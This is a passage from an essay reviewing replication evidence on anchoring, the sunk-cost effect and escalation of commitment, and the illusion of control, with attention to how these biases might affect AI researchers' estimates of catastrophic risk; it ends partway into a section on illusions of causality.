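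A meta-analysis had put the incidental anchoring effect at d = 0.40 even after correction for bias. In *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack recoded the same studies using the test on which each had based its claim, added a new study, and got a corrected effect close to zero. About 73% of the published tests had succeeded, but his z-curve analysis estimated that only about 6% of all such tests would, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. The best surviving result comes from an auction of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of one car had a small influence on bids for the next (d of about 0.2). But bidders were paying attention to that price, and it was related to what they were buying.

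A comment on the LessWrong post describes an experience that seems to contradict this. About a dozen people at a forecasting workshop estimated the probability of a future event. Half had a number around 50 printed in the corner of the page, where a page number might go, and half had a number around 2. The first group's average estimate was roughly ten times the second's. The commenter, who had used the internet and given a best guess, remained baffled. But with six people in a group, one extreme answer can produce a gap like this. If five people say 2% and the sixth says 90%, the average is almost 17%. Many Labs 2 is better evidence than the workshop because it had several thousand participants.

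Visibly random numbers are a harder case, because participants do have to think about them. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, an anchoring index of 0.36. The statistician Andrew Gelman has repeated this in class with slips of paper stating that a computer chose the number at random. He reports that the answers generally shift in the expected direction.

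The evidence for anchoring in prices is less consistent. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy items such as a cordless keyboard or a bottle of wine at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more for every item. A close replication in Sweden got similar results. But two later experiments, in which researchers rolled dice in front of the participants and asked for selling prices, found no effect. The dice may have made the anchor's randomness harder to ignore, or people may resist an anchor more when they are selling.

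Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than early studies reported. The effect was weaker for selling prices and for anchors that didn't match the item, and stronger when the anchor was not random. Financial incentives made no discernible difference overall, although *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports a contrary result.

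### Why a number might pull an estimate

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens and disagree about why. The explanations matter here because they differ on whether an anchored person believes the answer.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor, adjust toward a more plausible value and stop too soon. They gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by too little.

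If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested a formal version of this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options so that they could respond faster. Those two studies are weak evidence against the model, since time pressure can't strengthen an effect that isn't there. The researchers would discard the current version of the model, but they still expect some model of adjustment to be the most promising.

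If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, distraction should also strengthen it. In three replications with 657 people, Röseler and his coauthors (2024) found that anchoring was robust, but that cognitive load, warnings about the effect, and how much people enjoyed thinking made no difference to it. In the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, load did strengthen anchoring, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement. The researchers who ran that experiment judged their results most consistent with adjustment and with accounts based on noise, or random variation in judgment.

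Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed selective accessibility instead. On their account, people who consider whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles briefly entertain the idea that it is about that long and recall facts that fit, such as the number of states it crosses. They still have those facts in mind when they estimate its length. This would explain why a number on a phone or a restaurant sign has no effect, since nobody tests it as a possible answer.

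The evidence that selective accessibility causes anchoring is poor. In 2019, Adam Harris and colleagues reported several failures to replicate one of the theory's key results. Štěpán Bahník later reported that anchors did not activate examples associated with the anchor's value, as the theory says they should. The results of the preregistered experiment also fit selective accessibility less well than adjustment. Klein and colleagues found very large effects without asking participants to compare anything with the anchor, though participants may have done so anyway.

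According to Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon's scale distortion theory, published in 2012, an anchor changes the number people use to express a judgment, but not the judgment itself. After someone has been thinking about 70 miles, 1,000 miles sounds very long, so a smaller number seems enough to describe a long river. The theory fits the weak effects of anchors from other dimensions, and it could explain why anchoring vanished when Röseler, Incerti and colleagues replaced typed numbers with other ways of answering. But in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník reported anchoring that the theory cannot explain.

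If scale distortion is even partly right, an anchor might raise a researcher's stated probability of catastrophe from 5% to 10% without making the researcher more worried. Under selective accessibility, the anchor would bring new reasons to mind, and the researcher might act on them. To find out whether the belief had changed, someone would have to look at the researcher's choices, such as which project they were willing to work on.

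### Nobody can yet identify an anchoring-prone person

It would be useful to know which forecasters are most swayed by anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined whether any test can show this by reanalysing 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered more than one anchoring question.

One of their scores shows how far an answer has moved from the anchor toward the truth:

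score = (estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor)

If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, an estimate of 5.1 scores 0.9 and an estimate of 5.6 scores 0.4, so the second person stayed closer to the anchor. If susceptibility to anchoring were a stable trait, the same person should also stay closer on the next question. But scores on one question barely predicted scores on another. Across four scoring methods, the average correlation between questions was 0.126, and only 33 of the 146 correlations exceeded 0.3, a common minimum for a usable test.

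Asking more questions makes a test more reliable, because chance errors partly cancel. For k questions with an average correlation of r, the usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is roughly

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the typical study's six questions and a correlation of 0.126, alpha is about 0.46. Reaching the conventional minimum of 0.7 would take 17 questions. Even that might not help, because the studies with reliable scores were mostly measuring something other than susceptibility to anchoring. When all the anchors were high, for example, people who tend to guess high on everything appeared to be swayed by the anchors.

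An effect can be strong on average and still fail to distinguish people. If an anchor moves everyone by about the same amount, the small differences that remain are mostly chance. Susceptibility may also change from hour to hour, or there may be no such trait. In any of these cases, a critic can't use AI researchers' scores on anchoring questions about rivers and mountains to conclude that one of them is too easily anchored to be trusted on extinction. The 41 studies contained no data from experts, although Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled evidence of anchoring in legal judgments.

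Röseler and colleagues left out one kind of study that does give consistent scores. In these experiments people make an estimate, receive advice and then revise, and some reliably move further toward the advice than others. But people's own first estimates also influence their revisions, so a small revision may mean stubbornness and a large one may mean respect for the adviser. These experiments are much closer to what happens when a forecaster reads someone else's probability of catastrophe, but interpreting them requires deciding when moving toward a number is a mistake.

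### Published probabilities of catastrophe

A published probability of catastrophe meets the conditions for strong anchoring. It is on the same scale as the answer, and people making their own estimate are likely to compare the two. Unlike a random number, it may also come from someone with relevant knowledge.

The LessWrong post illustrates this point with aliens who abduct a human and ask whether they first built their "Hivemind Drive" more or less than 40 million years ago, then ask for its exact age. Even a human who knew all about anchoring would be foolish to ignore the 40 million. The post adds that anchors have the most influence on quantities people know least about, such as daily births, which is what we would expect if people are learning from them. But this pattern doesn't show that they are, because adjustment theory also predicts it. Someone who knows little has a wide range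 of plausible answers and can stop adjusting a long way from the truth.

There is a standard rule for combining two estimates. If both are unbiased, with independent errors that follow bell curves, the best combination is

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × other estimate

where w is the variance of one's own error divided by the sum of the two variances. (The variance is the standard deviation squared.) Someone who trusts both estimates equally should set w at one half. Rearranged, the formula gives

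w = (new estimate − own estimate) / (other estimate − own estimate)

The high anchor on the Mississippi question, 2,000 miles, had a pull of 0.58. Sensible students would produce that result if they took the anchor to be the estimate of someone slightly better informed than they were. If the students made a mistake, it was to think that the experimenters had chosen the number because it was an informed estimate.

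An expert who moves from 2% to 6% after reading a colleague's estimate of 10% may be anchored or may be learning. The size of the move doesn't show which. That depends on whether the colleague had evidence or arguments that the expert hadn't already taken into account. People who move toward a number in a product name or the result of a dice roll are plainly making an error, but the effect is weakest or absent in those cases.

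The case for treating anchoring as an error is strongest for questionnaires. Roy-Stang and Davies imagine someone who is asked whether AGI will arrive before 2050 and then asked for a year. This closely matches the standard anchoring procedure, and the survey's designer may have picked 2050 only because it is a round number. If so, a respondent who treats it as a hint gives weight to an uninformative number. Their other example, a respected researcher's forecast about jobs, is advice, and colleagues may be right to move their own estimates toward it.

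Yudkowsky's suggestion that the *Terminator* films act as an anchor has much less support. Later experiments have shown that a number has little or no effect on people's estimates when it is merely present or measures something other than what they are estimating. A film about a robot war doesn't even give viewers a probability to compare with their own.

Anchoring also does not imply that experts underestimate the danger. Suppose a forecaster would say 2% unprompted. Her answer should be lower if an interviewer first mentions 0.38%, the median forecasting expert's figure in the 2022 tournament, and higher if the interviewer mentions the 10% from Kauk's survey of language models. Someone who blames anchoring for complacency would have to show that the experts had mostly seen numbers below their own unprompted estimates. Even then, the shift would be an error only if those estimates were not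 already too high. In the Mississippi experiment, students who saw no anchor were further from the truth than those who saw the high anchor.

Anchoring is a reason to be careful about counting opinions. If 20 researchers say 10% after reading the same 10% estimate, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 20 separate judgments. A survey can reduce the problem by collecting each person's estimate before showing any figure. It can also measure the problem by first asking a random half of respondents whether the risk is above or below 1%, and the other half whether it is above or below 20%. If the two groups' median estimates were then 3% and 8%, the anchoring index would be 5/19, or about 0.26.

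## Sunk cost and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and cannot get back. It stays the same whatever the person does next, so in standard economic theory it should not influence the decision. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let it influence the decision anyway, as when someone drives through a blizzard to a game because the ticket was expensive.

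The 2018 list of biases treats the sunk cost effect and escalation of commitment as the same thing, but past spending is only one possible reason for persisting with a failing project. A manager may also persist to avoid admitting a mistake, because the project is nearly finished, or because the next stage has a fair chance of success. To find out whether sunk cost is responsible, researchers have to compare people who face the same future and differ only in what they have already spent.

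*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) distinguishes utilisation decisions from progress decisions. In a utilisation decision, the person has paid in full and only chooses whether to use the purchase. In a progress decision, the person has to keep paying or lose everything invested so far. Developing an AI model involves a series of progress decisions, but the best replication evidence comes from a utilisation decision.

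### A football game on a freezing day

For Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues asked 6,330 people to imagine they had a ticket to see their favourite football team play an important game on a freezing day. Some imagined they had paid for the ticket and others that it had been free. Everyone rated how likely they were to go, from 1 (definitely stay at home) to 9 (definitely go). People who imagined paying gave higher ratings (d = 0.27, 99% interval 0.20 to 0.34). The original 2009 study found a similar effect (d = 0.23, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.50), but its interval included zero, so that result alone was compatible with no effect.

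Of the 36 samples, 18 produced a significant result, which is close to what a small, real effect should produce. If the true d is 0.3, a study with the median sample size of 103 people reaches significance only about a third of the time. Larger samples reach it more often, and with a d of 0.31, the unweighted average across samples, about 15 of the 36 should have been significant. With no effect, chance would have produced about one significant result in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. No sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

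The results also varied only slightly more than chance predicts (I² = 9%). Klein and colleagues found no detectable difference between American and foreign samples, or between lab and online samples. The 18 samples without a significant result were therefore probably too small to detect the bias.

### Ski trips, theatre tickets and an obsolete plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985) reported the classic experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. In one, they asked students to imagine having bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan, and later a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

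Sunk cost may not be the whole explanation. In another version, students won a free trip to either place and learned what each was worth, and 44 of 86 still chose Michigan over the trip they expected to prefer. They had paid for neither trip, so something else must have influenced them, perhaps a reluctance to pass up the more valuable prize. When Arkes and Blumer gave the original question to another 181 students, only 34% chose Michigan. Students who had taken economics courses did no better than the others.

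Arkes and Blumer also tested real purchases by randomly charging the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theatre $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $13 group and 3.29 in the $8 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The early difference is weak evidence because it rests on one-tailed tests with fewer than 20 people per group, and the main analysis of the whole season found no significant effect of price.

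Their question about an obsolete plane is closer to an AI project. Students imagined running an airline with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar could not detect. When the work was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students imagined that the company had spent nothing and that an employee proposed building such a plane for $1 million. Only 10 of them would have approved it.

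For a final $1 million, however, the first group would get a $10 million plane, while the second would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and tried a version in which the new plane cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students would have had to spend ten times as much as the first group. Neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the finished product constant, so part of the gap may reflect a sensible preference for finishing something nearly done.

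In one experiment, Arkes and Blumer measured belief as well as choice by asking 158 students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 among those who had imagined the earlier spending and 34 among the others (d of about 0.32). This difference was barely significant, and the comparison was again between a $10 million plane and a $1 million one. They did not repeat the question with matched costs, and they could not say whether optimism made people invest or the decision to invest made them optimistic.

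### Why a past payment might matter

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, offers one explanation. In this theory, each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars hurts by √x, that sitting through a blizzard is as bad as losing $9, and that watching the game gives 3 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket would gain 3 and lose √9 = 3 by going, so going and staying are equally good. Someone who paid $16 for the ticket feels a loss of √16 = 4 by staying at home. If this person goes, the blizzard is added to a loss that already exists:

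3 − √(16 + 9) = −2

A result of −2 is better than −4, so the person who paid goes to the game.

Arkes and Blumer favored the explanation that people do not want to appear wasteful. They asked 89 students to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and to say which they would eat if they had to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one.

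On either explanation, people can judge their prospects accurately and still make a poor choice. For example, a fan who goes to a game because they have already paid for the ticket may know exactly how cold it will be.

### Staw's investment task

Research on escalation starts with Barry Staw's 1976 experiment. Business students played a financial executive at a company that put $10 million into one of two product lines. Some made this choice themselves, while others learned that someone else had made it. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Participants gave far more to a failing product line when they had chosen it themselves.

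The company had already spent the first $10 million in every condition, so sunk cost can't explain the difference between the groups. Staw varied personal responsibility, which is another possible cause of escalation.

Later tests of that cause have given inconsistent results. In the Economics and Business Review (2021), Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported a replication with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever product line was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But the replication left out a step in which Staw's responsible participants wrote a short justification of their first choice, and writing it may have made them more committed.

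FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists this failed replication and a 2022 replication with mixed results. A preregistered test in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partially supported Staw's findings. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, adapted the task to the standard methods of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. Responsibility may well matter in some settings, but the effect is not dependable enough to assume in an AI company.

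### What the pooled studies show

Roth and colleagues pooled 100 effect sizes from experiments that varied how much money people had already spent.

| Samples | Number | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Utilisation decisions | 38 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| Progress decisions | 62 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Progress decisions, students | 46 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
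| Progress decisions, non-students | 12 | −0.21 | −0.68 to 0.26 |

The results varied widely between studies, with an I² of about 93%. For progress decisions, the average effect among non-students was slightly negative and compatible with zero. The gap between students and non-students was no longer significant once Roth and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies, so it may not be due to the participants. Only three samples consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions, which is too few to establish how professionals behave.

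Roth and colleagues did not correct the average for publication bias. They calculated that it would take 148 missing studies with an average effect of zero to reduce the overall d to 0.2, but that doesn't show how many studies are missing. Multi-lab results for other effects have often been half the pooled average or less. Halving the 0.44 for progress decisions would give about 0.2, slightly below the result for the football ticket.

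Jackson et al. (2018) describe a 2012 review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues as covering over 160 studies of escalation and finding strong evidence that people who have already spent more money or time escalate more. In real projects, though, past spending usually increases along with personal responsibility and closeness to completion, so this link does not isolate the effect of the spending itself.

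More recent replications have tested whether the sunk-cost effect applies to time as well as money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) recruited 821 Americans to repeat experiments from 2001, after reviewers had approved their plan. Participants choosing between two projects favoured the one in which they had imagined investing, whether the investment was money (a correlation of 0.23, or a d of roughly 0.47) or time (0.32, or roughly 0.68). The original study had found almost no effect for time. Mental effort may be different, since Bogdanov et al. (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to find a sunk-cost effect for it.

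### When the choices are real

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, and the results are less consistent when the decisions are real. Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no consistent sign that those who paid more used it more. Roth and colleagues suggest that buyers may not have been thinking about the price, and that they were under less pressure to use the product because they could store it.

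Daniel Friedman and colleagues built a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral tested the same people with hypothetical scenarios and a behavioural task. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where higher past costs made them less likely to continue.

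Ned Augenblick reported a sunk-cost effect in penny auctions, where bidders pay even if they lose. So the effect isn't confined to questionnaires, but a researcher who finds it by asking people about a hypothetical project can't assume the same people will show it when they spend real money.

### Software projects

The 2018 list cites work by Mark Keil and colleagues from 2000 as evidence that software teams are especially prone to escalation. One of Keil's studies from that year surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of projects showed some escalation. That suggests escalation is common in software, but an auditor can count a project as escalated without knowing why the team continued. The survey also compared several explanations, and the one that best distinguished escalated projects from non-escalated ones included closeness to completion as a reason to continue.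 The survey does not show how many teams would have stopped if they had spent less.

Another of Keil's studies from 2000 came closer to isolating sunk cost. In matched laboratory experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore, participants read about a troubled software project and were more willing to continue it when more money had already been spent, although the project was imaginary.

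Neither study shows that software developers are more susceptible to sunk costs than people in other industries. Showing this would require giving both groups the same decision.

### Good reasons to continue

Northcraft and Wolf argued in 1984 that many apparent cases of irrational persistence make economic sense. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to go on waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. Projects can work in the same way. A company choosing between its current design and a new one should continue if

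p₁V₁ − c₁ > p₂V₂ − c₂

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success and c the remaining cost, with 1 for the current design and 2 for the new one. Past spending does not appear in the formula, but it often reduces c₁.

Suppose either design would be worth $100 million if it worked. The current one needs another $10 million and has a 40% chance of success, so continuing is worth $30 million on average. The new one would cost $70 million and has a 90% chance, so switching is worth $20 million. The company should therefore continue with the current design, even though it will probably fail. Switching may also mean retraining staff, replacing tools and breaking contracts, all of which increase c₂.

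A company can also fund one more round of work and then decide again whether to continue. If the round costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of rescuing a product worth $10 million, it returns $2 million on average. The round will still fail four times out of five, and someone who later studied only the failures would conclude that the company should not have paid for it. Even a failed round may teach the team something useful for its next product.

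Managers may also continue a project to protect their reputation, because cancelling it may make them look incompetent or worry investors. Continuing can therefore be rational for the manager even when it harms the company.

Stopping a project too early is also a mistake, and an account of escalation that counts only projects continued too long misses it. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in two experiments with innovation managers that past failures affected later escalation differently depending on whether the manager had persisted with a bad project or abandoned a promising one.

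### A costly model that is hard to make safe

The 2018 example involves a team with a powerful model that is hard to make safe. If the company has already spent $500 million on the model, the research gives some reason to expect that this spending will push the team toward keeping it.

The football-ticket result gives a rough idea of how strongly past spending might push teams to continue. Suppose that teams' willingness to continue follows a bell curve and that past spending raises it by 0.27 standard deviations. If half of all teams would otherwise have continued, about 61% now would. If the case for stopping was so strong that only 5% would have continued, 8% to 9% now would. The effect would matter most when the decision was already close. These figures assume that the effect transfers from a sports fan's hypothetical choice to a company's real decision, which nobody has shown.

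"Failing" also means something different for an AI model than it did in the experiments. The plane in Arkes and Blumer's story was commercially obsolete, and the product line in Staw's task was losing money. A model that is hard to make safe may still be the company's best product, and its expected revenue could be reason enough to keep it.

Even if sunk costs make developers continue a project, a claim about risk assessment also requires that they underestimate the danger. Developers who put the chance of a disaster at 10% and carried on might be reckless, but their persistence would not show that 10% was too low. The best evidence that sunk costs change beliefs is the seven-point difference in Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment, which has the problems already described and concerns financial success. Developers could be too optimistic about sales and still judge the danger correctly.

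A direct test would give AI developers the same safety results and remaining costs, and vary only the amount already spent. The developers would decide whether to continue and, separately, estimate how likely the model was to cause serious harm. If past spending affected only the decision to continue, sunk cost would be a problem for decisions about AI but not a reason to revise the developers' risk estimates.

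Even if past investment distorts beliefs, it need not make people underestimate the danger of AI. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI might be reluctant to accept evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed.

If the bias affects the decision and not the estimate, a more accurate estimate won't remove it. A company could have people who didn't start the project decide whether to continue, but the mixed evidence on responsibility gives little assurance that this would help. Another common suggestion is to make managers account for their decisions. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one failed replication of a well-known study of that remedy and no other replications of it.

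## Illusion of control

Past spending may influence what developers do without changing what they believe. The illusion of control is a mistaken belief, so it would bear more directly on risk estimates. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined it as an expectation of success that is too high for the objective odds. She thought that people fall into it when a game of chance resembles a game of skill, and she identified four features that create the resemblance: choice, familiarity, involvement and competition.

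Langer tested the effect of choice by selling office workers $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. 27 people picked their own tickets, and the experimenter gave 26 others tickets matched to those picks. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and let each owner name a price. The people who had picked their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

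The prices people asked for their tickets don't show that they misjudged the odds, which were the same for every ticket. Someone who picked a favourite player may have asked for more because they wanted to keep the card, or because they dreaded selling it and then seeing it win.

Another of Langer's experiments is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Participants learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once, and could then swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that 64% of those who learned their numbers gradually kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of those who learned them all at once. The first group was also more confident of winning, although fear of regret could still explain some of the refusals to swap.

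### What the meta-analyses pooled

The 2018 list of biases relies on a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments by Paul Presson and Victor Benassi. Few of the researchers asked people directly how much control they had. Most inferred it from measures such as the price of a ticket or a forecast of future coin flips. Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, notes that the meta-analysis found smaller effects for direct questions. Asking about control may remind people that they are playing a game of chance.

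Presson also points out that Langer defined the illusion as expecting more success than the objective odds warrant, but compared groups only with each other. One group can expect more success than another without overestimating its chances.

In one study, 91 undergraduates did three tasks in which earlier researchers had found an illusion of control. They predicted coin flips, tried to make a die land on a chosen colour by concentrating, and judged whether pressing a key turned on a light. Their answers on the coin and die tasks were modestly correlated (0.21 to 0.40), but overestimating the key's effect had almost no correlation with any of those answers (0.04 to 0.08). These results give little sign of a general tendency to overestimate one's control across situations, which the argument about AI assumes developers have.

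Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, pooled later experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.75). They warned that the experiments measured such different things that they might not all concern the same phenomenon. Pooled averages often shrink in large replications. Langer's best-known experiment tested the effect of choice, and a single team has since run a series of tests large enough to show whether choice has any effect.

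### Choosing a ticket and expecting to win

Klusowski et al. (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, report 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. They had expected the effect to be robust. In the first experiment, people either picked three numbers from 1 to 6 or were given three at random, then entered an online lottery with a 50% chance of winning 20 cents. In others, people bet part of a 50-cent bonus, played lotteries with unknown odds, or tasted one of several identical-looking chocolates.

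| What people judged or did | d for choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their chance in a dice lottery | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |
| Bet on a dice number | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.20 |
| Bet on a number with unknown odds | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.22 |
| Predicted satisfaction with an unlabelled chocolate | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.27 |
| Bet when some numbers really were better | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
| Predicted satisfaction with a labelled chocolate | 0.95 | 0.74 to 1.15 |

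In the first four rows, choosing gave people no advantage, and they didn't act as if it had. In the last two, choosing helped because the numbers had winning chances from 10% to 60% or the labels showed which chocolate was which, and people responded to that advantage. Insensitive measures therefore can't easily explain the null results.

In four more experiments, choosers did seem to have an illusion of control. Participants saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which contained a $1 prize, and estimated the probability that their own box held it. In the first experiment with three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% among choosers and 32.1% among people who were randomly assigned a box (d = 0.29).

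Klusowski et al. suspected that some people already had a hunch about the boxes and that choosing merely let them act on it. Suppose one person in five thinks that a particular box has a 50% chance and that the other two have 25% each. Everyone else gives each box a third. When people choose, those with a hunch take their favourite, so the average estimate for one's own box is

0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%

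When a computer assigns the boxes at random, people with a hunch get their favourite only a third of the time. Their average estimate for their own box is then

(50% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 33.3%

which is the same as everyone else's. The choosers look more confident by more than three percentage points, although choosing has changed nobody's mind.

To separate the two explanations, Klusowski et al. looked at the highest probability that each person gave to any box. This figure should be higher after a choice if choosing inflates confidence, but the same with or without a choice if the hunch comes first. In the final experiment, the average was 38.0% among people who answered before any selection, 37.3% among those who had just chosen, and 40.6% among those who had just received a random box. Choosing did not raise the figure in the previous experiment either. In the two experiments, 33% and 26%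 of people gave the boxes unequal chances before any selection, even though they had been told that the chances were equal.

In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people from a different online panel. They counted a belief as irrational if a person gave any of the three boxes a probability outside 33% to 34%. By that measure, 22.0% of people who chose a box held irrational beliefs, compared with 22.2% of those who received a random box and 20.7% of those asked beforehand.

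Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so Monson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they compared choosers with people who had a random box, the results were 50 times as likely if choice made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. When they compared choosers with people asked beforehand, the results were 22 times as likely.

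Superstition predicted irrational beliefs much better than choice did. Monson and colleagues measured superstition with an 11-question scale covering topics such as horoscopes, fate and unlucky numbers. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of an irrational belief by about 1.09, so a ten-point difference more than doubled them. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people arrived at the study with these beliefs.

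Clark and Wohl ask whether Klusowski et al. were attacking a straw man. Lottery players often pick birthdays or avoid sequences such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so their beliefs guide their choices. Clark and Wohl regard choice as one of several things that can amplify a belief that the game is more than chance. The experiments found no such amplification, but Klusowski et al. did not test familiarity, competition or long involvement, so these could still have an effect. Monson and colleagues add that their task was a single quick guess, and that a choice might matter more to people who had spent longer on it.

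### Older failures and tests with real money

Researchers had trouble replicating Langer's effects much earlier. Clark and Wohl describe how Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce them with coins and dice. In 1995, Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported that all four of their attempts to replicate the effect of choice had failed. They thought the effect might exist but was too unstable to predict.

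In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2015) tested 331 people, mostly German students, with real money. Each player faced 100 boxes, one of which hid a bomb, and earned 10 euro cents for every box collected, but lost everything if the bomb was among them. Dice determined the bomb's position after the player finished collecting. In the standard version, a computer collected one box per second until the player told it to stop, and an experimenter rolled the dice. Other players clicked to collect each box or rolled the dice themselves.

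Players who felt more in control should have taken more boxes, but the groups barely differed. Players took an average of 49.2 boxes in the standard version, 47.1 when they clicked, and 50.3 and 49.2 in the two groups that rolled the dice. Their estimates of their chance of winning were also similar, with group averages between 50.6% and 51.8%. Filippin and Crosetto concluded that money makes the illusion disappear. But money can't be the whole explanation, because Klusowski et al. found no effect when people only imagined picking a chocolate.

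People may enjoy control without believing that it helps. Filippin and Crosetto describe an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy in which 68% of participants preferred to roll the die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did so when it cost 5% of their money.

Some smaller studies did find that choice affected beliefs. *The deployment of personal luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) reported that people with a choice felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game*, an experiment with 100 people, found that choice increased the sense of control but not risk taking. These results deserve less weight than the much larger preregistered tests, which also show how choosers can appear overconfident when choosing has had no effect on them.

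### Early wins

Another part of the original research has held up better. Langer and Roth asked people to predict 30 coin flips and told everyone that 15 of their predictions were right, regardless of how the coin landed. Some were told that most of their successes came in the first half, some in the second half, and some evenly throughout. When asked how many of the next 100 flips they would predict correctly, people with early successes said 54 on average, those with evenly spread successes said 51, and those with late successes said 49.

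Nobody can predict a fair coin, so the right answer is 50. Presson notes that Langer and Roth did not test whether 54 was significantly higher than 50. In a 1980 replication by Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno, the early winners' average did not differ significantly from 50, while the average for people who had started badly was significantly lower. The clearest error, at least in that experiment, was pessimism after a bad start.

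*Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (Eben et al., 2023) repeated the coin experiment online with 289 people and a preregistered plan. Early winners again rated their own ability to predict the coin higher than the other groups rated theirs. The largest difference was g = 0.49, smaller than Eben et al. had expected. At that size, a random early winner gives a higher rating than a random person from the comparison group about 64% of the time. A second experiment by Eben et al. also reproduced the effect of early wins, although FORRT labels it "mixed".

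The order of wins and losses does not always have this effect. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova et al., 2013) found that people felt most control when their success rate rose over time. A team could gain confidence from a lucky start or from a run of recent improvements, and the experiments don't yet show which matters more.

### Coincidences that look like causes

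In the form of the illusion most relevant to safety work, people often conclude that an action works because they take it often and things often go well. In *Illusions of causality*, Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review two decades of their own experiments on this error.

In a typical experiment, participants act as doctors and see the records of 40 or 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Some patients take a drug and some recover, but the drug does nothing. At the end, participants rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100. There are four kinds of patient:

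| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a | b |
| Did not take it | c | d |

The standard measure of the drug's effect is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

Δp = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

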